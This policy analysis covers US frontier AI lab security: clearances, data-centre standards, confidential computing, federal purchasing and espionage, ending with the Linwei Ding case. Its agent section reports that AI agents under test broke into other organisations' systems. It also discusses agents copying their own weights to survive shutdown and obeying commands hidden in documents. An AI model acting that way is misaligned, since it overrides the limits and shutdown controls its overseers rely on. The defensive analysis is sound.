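The clearance process has some shortcuts. The government can grant temporary access for up to a year if its early checks find nothing adverse. It also accepts earlier investigations that are recent and thorough enough, so a lab can save months by hiring someone from the NSA. An agency can also take on a researcher as a consultant and clear her through its own procedures, without first clearing her employer. This could work for one adviser, but would be an awkward way to brief a whole security team.

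### The review of foreign owners

Frontier labs need huge amounts of money, and some of it comes from abroad, so DCSA must consider what the government calls foreign ownership, control or influence. This exists when a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's decisions in a way that might expose classified information or harm classified work. That power may come from shares, a contract or the ability to choose a director.

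A foreign minority stake does not automatically disqualify a company from a security clearance. Officials consider the size and source of the stake, whether a foreign government is behind it, that country's record of spying on the United States, the company's own record and how sensitive the information is. If they decide that the company is under foreign influence, it is ineligible until it has put suitable protections in place (eCFR).

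The protections vary with the investor's power. If a small shareholder has no right to a board seat, the directors may only have to pass a resolution denying that shareholder access to classified information. If the investor appoints a director, the company may need an agreement that adds cleared American directors and a security committee. Owners with outright control may have to give their voting rights to cleared Americans.

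These arrangements protect the government's secrets but not necessarily the lab's. An investor that cannot see classified documents may still receive detailed briefings about an unreleased model, so a facility clearance is weak evidence that a lab has secured its model weights.

### The route for critical infrastructure

The Department of Homeland Security runs a separate programme for critical infrastructure, the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program. The department can clear people at private companies and share classified information with them to improve cybersecurity (eCFR). It also does much of the work that a contractor's own security officer would normally do. Participants include banks and power plants, and each names a cleared contact who reports to the department (eCFR).

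A lab could use this route without a classified contract, and of the existing arrangements it comes closest to what Anthropic asked for. But a lab may not qualify, because frontier AI is not a critical infrastructure sector of its own. Homeland Security would also have to agree to admit it. Staff would still go through an investigation, and the department would still need the NSA or another agency to release the intelligence to it.

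### A lab with foreign investors and foreign researchers

A hypothetical lab has 800 employees. A Gulf state's investment fund owns 6 per cent of it and has no seat on the board. A Japanese company owns 12 per cent and appoints one of the seven directors. The chief executive is a naturalised American, and the head of security used to work at the NSA. Ten engineers can change the settings of the main training cluster. Six of them are not US citizens, including their manager, who is British.

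The lab wins a contract to build a model for an intelligence agency, and the agency sponsors the lab for a top secret facility clearance. DCSA would probably treat the case as complex. A board resolution might be enough for the Gulf fund, though the fund's link to a government would raise questions. The lab would need a fuller agreement to cover the Japanese company's director, and the board would formally exclude him from classified information. The lab could not count on an interim clearance in the meantime because, as Jones explains, DCSA expects a company to have dealt with any foreign ownership problem before granting one.

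Suppose a year later the lab has its clearance, and the chief executive and the head of security have theirs, with the extra approval for sensitive intelligence. The NSA can now tell them that an intruder is inside the training cluster. They cannot tell the British manager, even though Britain is a close ally. The government can give a non-citizen limited access when it urgently needs that person's rare skills for a specific contract, but this access excludes top secret material and all intelligence information. They also cannot tell the four American engineers, who have no clearances.

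The two leaders may pass on whatever the NSA has released in unclassified form. Leaving out the name of the foreign service isn't enough, because the existence of the intrusion may also be secret. The leaders can give broad orders that don't reveal it, such as changing every password and key or sharply limiting the data that leaves the cluster. The engineers can carry out these orders without knowing why, but doing so might stop a training run that costs millions of dollars, and they would not know which machine to examine first.

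Giving one of the American engineers a security clearance would only partly solve the problem. She could read the hostile server's address in a secure room and advise the leaders on which broad order would do the least damage. But she couldn't type the address into the lab's ordinary search tool, because that would put classified information on an unclassified system. To search for the intruder, she would still need the NSA to release the address.

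The lab should therefore get a few people cleared before an emergency and agree with the agencies on instructions that those people may give to everyone else. Anthropic's request would speed up the clearances. Agreeing on the instructions requires agencies to write more warnings that uncleared people can use.

### Objections

Critics of closer ties can object that clearances make labs dependent on the government. The government grants clearances and can withdraw them, so a company that earns a lot from classified work may be reluctant to refuse an official request. The risk is smaller if a lab has only a few cleared people who just receive warnings, because it would lose little money by falling out with the government. It is greater under OpenAI's proposal, in which the clearance exists to support contracts. Revocation is rare. Jones reports that DCSA suspended the effect of 24 facility clearances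 in the 2025 fiscal year and revoked none. But an agency can more easily pressure a company by ending its contract.

Secrecy can also divide a research team. A cleared researcher may learn about a weakness in a model and be unable to explain to her colleagues why they should fix it. Safety staff without clearances cannot check how a customer uses the model for classified work. A lab can limit the damage by keeping classified projects in a separate group that includes some safety researchers. This works well for threat briefings, which few people need to hear, but less well for a model trained on classified data, because the rest of the lab may need to know what the group learns from that model.

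The hardest objection to answer is that clearances exclude foreign staff. Labs recruit around the world, and Google told OSTP that hiring and keeping foreign experts was already difficult. If senior jobs in infrastructure or security came to require a clearance, many of the people best able to do them would be ineligible. Supporters can point out that most researchers never need classified information, but neither that nor processing clearances faster would help the British manager in the example.

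A lab also cannot use clearances as a general test of whether employees can be trusted with its model weights. The weights of a commercial model are not classified, so working with them doesn't justify a clearance request. A lab that wants the government to help vet these employees needs a different scheme.

### What the plan adopted

The AI Action Plan adopted neither request. The word "clearance" does not appear in AGORA's copy of the text, and no recommendation there covers faster approval of lab staff or companies in other words. The introduction to the White House document calls for "constant vigilance" against theft and misuse but does not mention clearances either.

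A few of the AI Action Plan's recommendations are related to clearances. One is for the security agencies to help leading developers protect themselves against hackers and insider threats. Officials could hardly discuss the most serious cases with staff who lack clearances, so they might speed up some clearances to carry out this recommendation, though the plan doesn't call for that. Other recommendations encourage agencies to use more classified computing and to recruit leading AI researchers. The recruitment is meant to bring researchers into government, but it could help the labs indirectly, since a researcher who later moved to a lab might already have a recent background investigation.

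The omission mattered less than it might have, because agencies already had the power to sponsor labs and DCSA could decide which cases to handle first. But it left officials without a White House instruction to cite when asking DCSA to handle a lab's case first. Jones mentions no fast track for frontier developers in the July 2026 guide. At the time, DCSA was replacing the computer system that handles sponsorships, but the part for facility clearances was not due until fiscal year 2028.

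### Defence contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

In practice, the labs got into classified work mainly through contracts and partners. In late 2024, before the consultation, Anthropic made its model Claude available to defence and intelligence agencies on classified systems through Palantir, a data company that already had the necessary clearances. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude built for national security customers. That month the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced contracts with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI.

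A contract of this kind gives a lab a possible sponsor for a facility clearance, but it doesn't prove that the lab has one, since much of the work may be unclassified. The companies have published little about how many cleared people they employ, though OpenAI said in February 2026 that cleared engineers would support the department's use of its models and that cleared safety researchers would stay involved. The researchers' involvement partly addresses the worry that safety staff cannot see classified work.

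Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, dealt more directly with the problem of uncleared engineers. Government specialists tested Claude in a top secret setting to find out whether it could reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. They then gave the company a sensitive but unclassified list of warning signs, which engineers without clearances could use to build a filter. Intelligence agencies could share signs of a break-in with companies in the same form.

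The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, giving the Defense Department and some others up to six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure normally aimed at suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use the same day.

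Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's measures. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation under a different law. This ruling kept Anthropic out of Defense Department contracts while the case continued, although other agencies could still work with it.

Trump's order and the designations could threaten clearances, even though neither was a decision about them. Under the rule in eCFR, officials may end a facility clearance once a company no longer needs access to classified information. A lab that loses its classified contracts in a dispute over autonomous weapons could therefore also lose the clearance that lets officials warn it about spies in its network, while the foreign intelligence service would still have reason to be interested in its models. The lab would have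 to find another agency to sponsor it or persuade Homeland Security to admit it to the infrastructure programme.

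## Security standards for AI data centres and federal purchasing rules

A lab can have cleared staff and timely warnings and still lose its model weights because its computers are easy to break into. Anthropic made four requests that bear on the computers themselves. It wanted:

- new cyber and physical security standards for the clusters that train and run AI models, written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency;
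- NIST standards for confidential computing, so that model weights and users' data stay encrypted even while a chip is working on them;
- purchasing requirements, for systems that support federal deployments, that would give companies "meaningful incentives" to improve their security;
- a study by the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence of the security that "highly agentic" models may need. These are models that carry out long tasks on their own, using other software as they go.

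Google was interested in similar technology but wanted research before standards. It proposed joint research on data centres, chips and confidential computing, along with pilots modelled on the AI Cyber Challenge, a Pentagon competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. It also suggested that NIST develop "guidelines for responsible scaling and security protocols". Responsible scaling means adding stronger safeguards as models become more capable, so these guidelines could have covered the theft of weights, though Google didn't say so. OpenAI mentioned standards for safeguarding frontier models as one task of its proposed voluntary partnership, and Lehane suggested that allied countries agree on common standards for protecting data centres.

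Standards suit problems that engineers already know how to solve, such as securing an administrator's account or limiting the data leaving a building, because a standard can require every lab to apply the solution. Research is more useful for protecting weights on tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, which engineers understand less well, and a standard written too early could commit the industry to a weak design. Anthropic therefore had the better case on clusters, where much of the work is applying known measures to new machines, and Google had a reasonable case for more research on confidential computing.

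### Why ordinary standards fit AI clusters badly

NIST cannot give orders to private companies, but its publications become binding when a law or contract refers to them. The best known, Special Publication 800-53, is a long catalogue of security measures, called controls, such as rules on who may hold an administrator's account. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's analysis, cites it as an example of a NIST text that federal contractors must now follow.

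*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, published in February 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of a cluster that trains frontier models. It found that many existing controls still apply, but that the standards were written for a different kind of facility. A typical company inspects traffic as it enters and leaves the network. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips, at speeds that can be too high for ordinary monitoring tools, and the network connecting them often has no point where an inspection device could be installed.

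Training also produces extra copies of the model. Chips in a large cluster often fail, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which training can restart. A lab that saved one every two hours during a 90-day run would write 1,080 of them, though it would probably delete most. A late checkpoint is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished weights. The think tank found that existing standards do too little to protect the systems that store checkpoints.

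Another weak point is the small management computer on each server's main board, which lets staff restart or repair the machine remotely. It runs independently of the server's operating system, so an intruder who controls it can bypass most of the security software. If one management network connects thousands of these computers, a single break-in can spread across the cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation recommended treating that network as one of the most sensitive in the building.

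It also recommended against writing a new standard from scratch. NIST could start with the strictest set of controls in its catalogue and add an overlay, a supplement that adapts them to a particular kind of system. This would be quicker, and auditors would already understand most of the resulting standard.

### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects model weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Anyone with enough control over the server can then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

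Suppose a lab rents servers from a cloud company to answer its customers' questions:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and sends them to the cloud company, but keeps the key on a server of its own.
2. A rented machine starts up and sets aside a protected area. Its hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software loaded there.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is called attestation. The report includes a random number that the lab has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
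4. The lab's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both are correct, it sends the key in a form that only the protected area can open.
5. The protected area decrypts the weights and runs the model. The hardware keeps the rest of the machine from reading them, and the answers leave in encrypted form.

The technique should prevent the cloud company's administrators from reading the model, although they can still switch the machine off. It should also prevent a hacker who has taken over the operating system, another customer on the same server, or a thief who steals the disks from reading it. It therefore addresses part of what *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), calls a "trust dilemma", in which the customer wants to hide data from the data centre's operator, the lab wants to hide its weights,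 and the operator fears that either may be running malicious code.

This hardware protection does little against several other kinds of theft. It won't stop a user from extracting the weights through a flaw in the approved software. An insider at the lab who can add programs to the approved list can add one that copies the weights out, unless a second person has to agree. A rival can still train its own model on the answers, and researchers can still take what they know to another employer. The lab must also trust the chipmaker, because the attestation report relies on the chipmaker's secret.

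Physical access to servers is a further problem. In October 2025 university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to monitor the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. On Intel machines they recovered the secrets used to sign attestation reports, and on AMD machines they recovered keys that software was using inside the protected area. With a stolen signing secret, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, so the lab's key server will send it the key that decrypts the weights. A few weeks earlier, researchers including some of the same people had published two related attacks on older memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind.

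Confidential computing can fail to isolate data from a data centre's operator if the operator, or a spy on its staff, can open the server and attach a device. Guo and Tomlinson therefore overstate its protection when they write that it keeps data isolated even from operators. The technology is still useful against remote hackers, who cannot attach anything. To guard against physical attacks, a lab also needs locked racks, guards, records of who opened which machine, and a key server that accepts requests only from known machines. Anthropic was right to ask for physical standards alongside those for confidential computing.

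A NIST standard could also spare labs some duplicated work. Each chipmaker has its own format for attestation reports, so a lab that uses chips from several makers must write and maintain a separate check for each. A common format, with rules for minimum software versions and for revoking stolen secrets, would let the lab apply one policy to all its chips.

### Tougher contracts or faster approval

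The companies disagreed more sharply over purchasing. Most cloud services must pass a security review called the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) before federal agencies can use them. An outside assessor checks the service against controls from NIST's catalogue (more than 300 at the middle of three levels), and the company must keep reporting on its security afterwards.

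Lehane complained that this takes 12 to 18 months, against one to three months for a commercial review, with "no clear evidence" that government data is any safer. He proposed a faster path for AI tools from companies that meet certain criteria. The criteria could include being incorporated in the US, approval of the company's foreign ownership, a facility clearance, a recent test by outside hackers with every finding addressed, and a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm checks a company's security controls. Agencies could also test tools on real data under commercial rules, possibly with a temporary waiver from FedRAMP. Vendors would still have to meet FedRAMP's monitoring requirements while they waited for full approval. Lehane estimated that agencies would get new services about a year earlier.

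Developers replace their best models several times a year, so an agency that waits 18 months to approve a model may find that its developer has already retired it. In the meantime, some employees will paste government documents into unapproved consumer chatbots.

The criteria are less convincing. One was that the company's model should rank in the top 20 of a recognised evaluation such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. A company can have a model that does well on such an exam and still have poor security. The facility clearance would also undo much of the time saved, since Lehane himself said that getting one can take a year or longer. For a start-up without one, the fast path could be slower than the ordinary one. A waiver that allows real data also exposes that data before the full review can find flaws that might leak it.

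Google also wanted quicker authorisation but proposed different changes. It asked agencies to accept each other's approvals as well as recognised industry certificates, to reuse documents companies had already submitted, and to replace periodic paperwork with automated monitoring. These changes would reduce repetition without removing any checks. They would also benefit Google, whose cloud already had many approvals.

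Google and Anthropic disagreed about federal purchasing rules. Google argued that agencies should not impose special requirements "just because a system includes AI components", while Anthropic wanted requirements that rewarded AI companies for stronger security. Google's position makes sense for a spam filter but is harder to defend for a frontier model, whose theft could damage national security even if the thief never saw a government document.

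Anthropic wanted the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to set up a working group on speeding up AI purchases while keeping strict security standards. FedRAMP mainly protects the government's data, whereas Anthropic's proposal was meant to protect the developer's model, so in principle an agency could do what all three developers wanted. It could shorten the FedRAMP review and add a short list of requirements for protecting model weights.

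The argument for using contracts this way is that labs left to themselves will tend to spend too little on security, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign state steals a lab's model, the lab loses some sales, while the public faces whatever the state does with it. A purchasing rule can correct some of this underspending without a new regulator, and a company that objects can decline the contract.

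However, labs may find it easy to turn down federal contracts. The Defense Department's 2025 contracts with the labs had a ceiling of $200 million each, and a company with billions of dollars in commercial sales might give that up rather than rebuild its data centres. Anthropic's wording also referred only to systems that support federal deployments. A lab could therefore put the government's copy of a model in a fortified data centre and keep identical weights in ten ordinary ones that serve the public, where a thief would go instead. To prevent this, a contract would have to cover every copy of the weights, including training checkpoints, which would cost far more and give officials a say over most of the lab's business.

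### What the plan said about data centres

Under the heading "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage", the AI Action Plan says these sites must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors" (quoted from AGORA's copy of the text). It recommends new technical standards, led by the Defense Department, the Intelligence Community, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, in collaboration with industry. It also recommends that agencies make more use of classified computing.

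This item resembles Anthropic's first request, but Anthropic wanted to protect American labs, while the AI Action Plan aims to protect the data centres where the government would run models on its secrets. The item covers data centres where models are "deployed", which leaves out the clusters where labs train them. It doesn't require labs to apply the standards to their commercial sites or offer them any incentive to do so. Labs could adopt the standards voluntarily, but a standard meant to stop the most capable spy agencies may be too demanding for a business that serves millions of people.

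One security recommendation elsewhere in the plan does apply to commercial data centres. It calls for keeping foreign adversaries' information technology out of AI infrastructure, including the energy and telecommunications systems that support it. The law firm Steptoe expected that this could lead to new Commerce Department rules on what data centres may install. Such rules could keep out equipment with a hidden back door but would not stop a hacker from using a stolen password to get in through American equipment.

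The AI Action Plan adopted neither the standards for confidential computing nor the study of agentic models. It did place a condition on federal contracts, a method Anthropic had suggested for another purpose. It told agencies to contract only with developers of large language models whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", but set no comparable condition on protecting weights. It also proposed a purchasing toolbox that would let any agency choose among several models while complying with laws on privacy, data governance and transparency. Its recommendations on government adoption don't mention FedRAMP.

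### NIST's draft of July 2026

NIST was slow to take up the standards item. In December 2025 it released the Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary guide to AI and cybersecurity that includes advice on securing the components of AI systems. But Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes it as a guide for organisations in any industry that are adopting AI tools, and frontier labs have unusual security problems. In March 2026 a slide from NIST (2026) still listed data centre standards among the agency's tasks under the plan.

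NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* announced an online workshop with the Defense Department's supercomputing programme, planned for 22 and 23 July. The agenda from NIST (2026) included talks on confidential computing for AI chips and on two competing proposals for securing labs. RAND's proposal was for level 3 of its scale, which covers threats from criminals and insiders, and the SL5 Task Force's was for level 5, which covers the top operations of the most capable states.

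NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft on 27 July and took comments until 25 September. Guo works in NIST's computer security division and Tomlinson at CAISI. They start from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers, divide an AI data centre into four zones (computing, storage, access and management) and identify the threats that differ from those facing a supercomputer. Unlike the plan's item, the draft covers AI data centres in general, including the kind of model-training cluster that the labs own or rent.

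The draft is voluntary for companies, and it doesn't automatically apply to the data centres that the plan addressed. Guo and Tomlinson note that NIST's standards apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems approve, and a data centre for spy agencies would normally be one. So far, NIST has produced advice for commercial operators, although the plan's item is about military data centres.

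Guo and Tomlinson's advice is fairly general. They recommend close monitoring, continuous checks on every user and device, and human approval for critical actions. They mention that some high-security data centres could limit the rate at which data passes through their gateways, which would slow the theft of model weights, but they give no figure for the limit and don't say which data centres should adopt one. They also briefly recommend confidential computing, without setting requirements.

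The draft also leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff; a related project is to cover these. Anthropic had asked for physical and cyber security together. The draft describes itself as groundwork for later guidelines and acknowledges that AI data centres still lack established security standards. There was no public sign of a final version by December 2026, 21 months after Anthropic filed.

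RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 controls, adapted from NIST's catalogue, to defend against 31 kinds of attack. RAND estimates that a developer could gradually put them in place within six to 12 months. An auditor could check a lab against this list, which would be difficult with the NIST draft. But level 3 isn't designed to stop the foreign intelligence services that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted help defending against.

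RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed from the start to run finished models at level 5. They would use data diodes, which physically restrict data to one direction, so an intruder who got a message in could not use the same line to take model weights out. The models' answers would leave only through separate channels with mathematically proven designs. RAND argues that builders could start now with proven technology. But the software would be fixed and connections limited, so it recommends these buildings for national security work, emergency work and trials. This is a plausible way to carry out the plan's item, though it would leave most of a lab's commercial computing unchanged.

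### Purchasing rules after the plan

Congress did more than the plan to put Anthropic's purchasing idea into effect. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys. Section 1513 covers model weights as well as software, and lists risks including insider threats, tampering and theft. The department is to draw on NIST's publications and its existing security rules for contractors, and the section provides for writing the requirements into contracts with companies that develop or host AI for it.

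The gap in Anthropic's proposal will remain unless the department applies the framework to every copy of a model it uses, which would require the labs that sell to it to protect their commercial clusters too. The act set no deadline for finishing the framework, only for a progress report to Congress in June 2026. It also doesn't bind labs without defence contracts, which in 2026 came to include Anthropic after the department excluded it in the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

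Mondaq expects NIST's data centre work to end up in contracts as well, since earlier NIST publications did, and it advised companies to use the comment period to ask for flexibility. Voluntary standards can become binding on contractors this way without a vote in Congress, so companies that dislike the requirements have a reason to try to weaken them while they are still optional.

FedRAMP changed quickly, mostly outside the plan. On 24 March 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x. This was 11 days after OpenAI and Google filed, too soon for their filings to have caused it. The new process replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks, and companies in its first trial could apply without an agency sponsor. In August 2025 the programme began prioritising AI assistants for federal workers.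 Google and OpenAI thus got much of the speed they wanted, but OpenAI did not get the general waiver it had asked for.

Also in August 2025, the purchasing agency opened USAi, a site where agencies can try models from several companies, much like the toolbox proposed in the plan. It also arranged for agencies to buy OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants for one dollar. Contracts that small gave the government little financial leverage to demand expensive security work. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the same agency on ways to evaluate AI systems, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). An evaluation could cover how a developer protects its model weights, but Edwards mentions no such requirement.

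### What companies should reveal

Federal buyers can reward good security only if they can tell which companies have it. Anthropic wanted the administration to encourage labs to share more about how they prevent theft, and hoped the labs would arrive at "a common standard of information disclosure". Google urged the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, help competitors copy a product, or give adversaries "a roadmap" around its protections. It preferred the model cards and technical reports that companies already publish.

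The two positions are partly compatible, because Anthropic asked the government to encourage disclosure and Google objected to mandatory disclosure. Much also depends on how detailed the disclosures are. A lab can reveal that two people must approve any export of its weights, or when an outside firm last tested its defences, without helping an attacker much. It should not publish the two people's names or the flaws the firm found, but it could share such details with officials in confidence. The model cards that Google favoured are a poor substitute for information about security, because they mostly describe what a model can do and how the company tested it.

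The AI Action Plan did not adopt Anthropic's idea, and California acted before the federal government. Its law SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Developers may leave out details that would endanger their security or reveal trade secrets, which addresses most of Google's objection.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of the reported terms is specific to theft. An auditor could ask how a company protects its weights, and a board committee could demand better protection, but NIST had not finished a standard for auditors to measure companies against. Unless the companies chose a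 list such as RAND's, each could define good security for itself.

### When the insider is an AI agent

Most security measures keep outsiders away from a model or limit what employees can do with it. AI agents complicate both because the lab gives them passwords, tools and access to internal systems. Confidential computing does not stop an agent from copying files it is allowed to use. Anthropic therefore asked for a study of "control over and security of" highly agentic models. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

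The plan does not instruct the Energy Department or the Director of National Intelligence to carry out that study. The nearest item is a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, led by the Pentagon's research agency with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It could produce useful methods, but its purpose is broader than deciding what security a lab needs. Guo and Tomlinson recognise the problem in one sentence, counting autonomous agents among a data centre's insiders, but propose no separate controls for these agents.

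NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA went further on 16 October 2026 with ten voluntary practices for labs that train or test agents, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies tell labs to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their setup. A lab should give an agent only the access it needs, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and be able to stop it quickly. The agencies are particularly concerned about the copying of model weights, since an agent that copied its own weights to another machine could keep running after the lab shut it down. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST linked the document to the plan's item on incident response, not the one on data centres.

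These practices are probably more useful to an engineer than the study would have been, but they came after the incidents that the study might have anticipated. Their definitions also draw an awkward distinction. The agencies use the term "control incident" for an agent that takes significant actions without instruction. If a foreign spy hides a command in a document and the agent obeys it, the agencies count the action as instructed and the incident as primarily an ordinary cyberattack. In both cases, the model's weights may be leaving the data centre, and the engineers on duty have to stop the transfer before they can tell which kind of incident it is.

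## Government help against espionage by foreign states

Warnings, clearances and standards help a lab defend its own buildings and networks. Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted the government to deal with espionage by foreign states.

Anthropic asked for "systematic collaboration" between frontier developers and US intelligence agencies to monitor what adversaries' AI can do. It wanted to include the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It also asked the administration to make adversaries' AI development "a top intelligence priority", to give early warning and support export controls.

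Lehane wanted intelligence about "economic espionage by China" and tools against it, but didn't describe the tools. Elsewhere he said the risks at sites in friendly countries included the theft of model weights and chip designs, and "unauthorized influence or access to data center operations". Google didn't ask for specific help against spies, although one of its former engineers was already under indictment for stealing AI secrets.

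### Watching foreign AI projects

Intelligence agencies cannot watch everything, so the president and the Director of National Intelligence rank subjects by importance. The ranking affects how many analysts and linguists work on a subject, and which office gets to use a satellite when two need it. Moving foreign AI to the top would take people away from other subjects, and Anthropic didn't suggest which subjects should lose them.

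Better knowledge of foreign AI projects would protect American labs indirectly. An agency that knows which problem a Chinese developer is stuck on can guess what Chinese spies will look for. It may also recognise a stolen model if a foreign company releases one it lacked the chips to train.

The agencies would need the labs' help because raw intelligence about AI is hard to interpret. Suppose a satellite image and an intercepted invoice suggest that a foreign company has put 50,000 advanced chips in one building. Engineers who train models for a living might estimate that each chip manages 400 trillion useful operations a second. In a 90-day training run, the cluster could then perform:

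50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

That is more than 10²⁶, the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 order required American developers to report a training run. The engineers could also judge whether the building has enough power, or whether the chips are more likely being used to answer customers' questions than to train a model.

Labs can also test foreign models once they are public. Anthropic told OSTP that it had tested R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and that the model answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording was plainly malicious. The Five Eyes partners would add intelligence from their own intercepts and informants. Britain has a direct interest because Google DeepMind is based in London.

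One difficulty is that the labs compete with the companies they would help to watch. A lab that wants tighter controls on a Chinese rival has a reason to exaggerate the rival's progress, so agencies would have to check its estimates against other evidence. A Chinese developer's secret methods would also be valuable to an American lab, and US policy forbids agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to give American firms a competitive advantage. An analyst could tell a lab that spies want its weights, but not how a Chinese competitor has cut the cost of training. That restriction would be hard to follow in a long conversation between engineers.

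### How a state could take a lab's secrets

A foreign state can break into a lab over the internet, use an employee, go through a supplier, or copy a model's abilities through the lab's public service. The help the government can add to the lab's own defences differs in each case.

In a remote intrusion, hackers use a stolen password or a software flaw to get into the network, then try to reach the machines that hold the weights. The lab can close the flaw and expel them, but it has no legal right to attack their servers and cannot arrest anyone. The NSA can watch those servers, the military can disrupt them, and prosecutors can ask a court for permission to act against machines in the United States. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that, with a court's permission, it had removed Chinese state hackers' malware from hundreds of American routers. Such operations mostly just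 delay the hackers, who can find other machines.

A state can also recruit an employee, or encourage someone it trusts to apply for a job at the company. The company can see what that person does at work, but it cannot tap their phone or find out whether they met an intelligence officer on holiday. The FBI may be able to do both if it has legal grounds, and the State Department can refuse a visa.

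But searching for spies can harm innocent researchers. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018, led to several failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. The department ended the programme in 2022 after critics complained that it treated such people as suspects. AI labs employ many researchers born in China, and a clumsy investigation could persuade some of them to return there with their knowledge.

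A foreign state can get into a well-defended lab through the lab's suppliers. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose software manages computer networks. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the update. A lab depends on cloud companies, maintenance crews and makers of server parts. It can inspect what it buys, but it seldom knows who controls its suppliers' own suppliers. The government can investigate those companies, block foreign takeovers of them or ban their equipment. Lehane suggested that data centres in friendly countries should ban Chinese-made equipment that creates security risks, and avoid relationships with the intelligence services of China and its allies.

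Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, requires no break-in. A foreign company can open accounts on a lab's public service, collect the answers and train its own model on them. The lab is best placed to detect this because the queries run on its servers. But the customers may use false names, and an intelligence agency is better able to find out who pays for the accounts. The government can also penalise a company that an American court would struggle to reach.

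### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from a frontier developer involved an employee. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that helps chips run AI efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued until May 2023. He copied text from the files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection.

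Ding took plans for the computers that train models, not a model itself. The plans included designs for two generations of Google's AI chip and for software that divides work among thousands of chips. Such secrets may stay useful for longer than the weights of one model, because a developer can apply them to each new model it trains. But they are harder to use, because a thief who wants to copy a chip needs a factory that can make it, while stolen weights run on chips he can buy or rent.

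In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By May 2023, Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company. A Zhisuan document described experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

The scheme unravelled within a few weeks:

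- **2 December 2023:** Ding uploads more files to a second personal account, and Google notices.
- **8 December:** He tells an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work. He signs a statement that he has deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier uploads.
- **14 December:** He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.
- **26 December:** He resigns.
- **29 December:** Google learns that he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing in November. It cuts off his access, searches his network history and finds the earlier uploads.
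- **6 January 2024:** The FBI carries out a search warrant, a day before his flight.

Google also checked its security footage and found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the colleague as an intern.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025, the month the consultation opened, the US Department of Justice raised this to seven counts of theft and added seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

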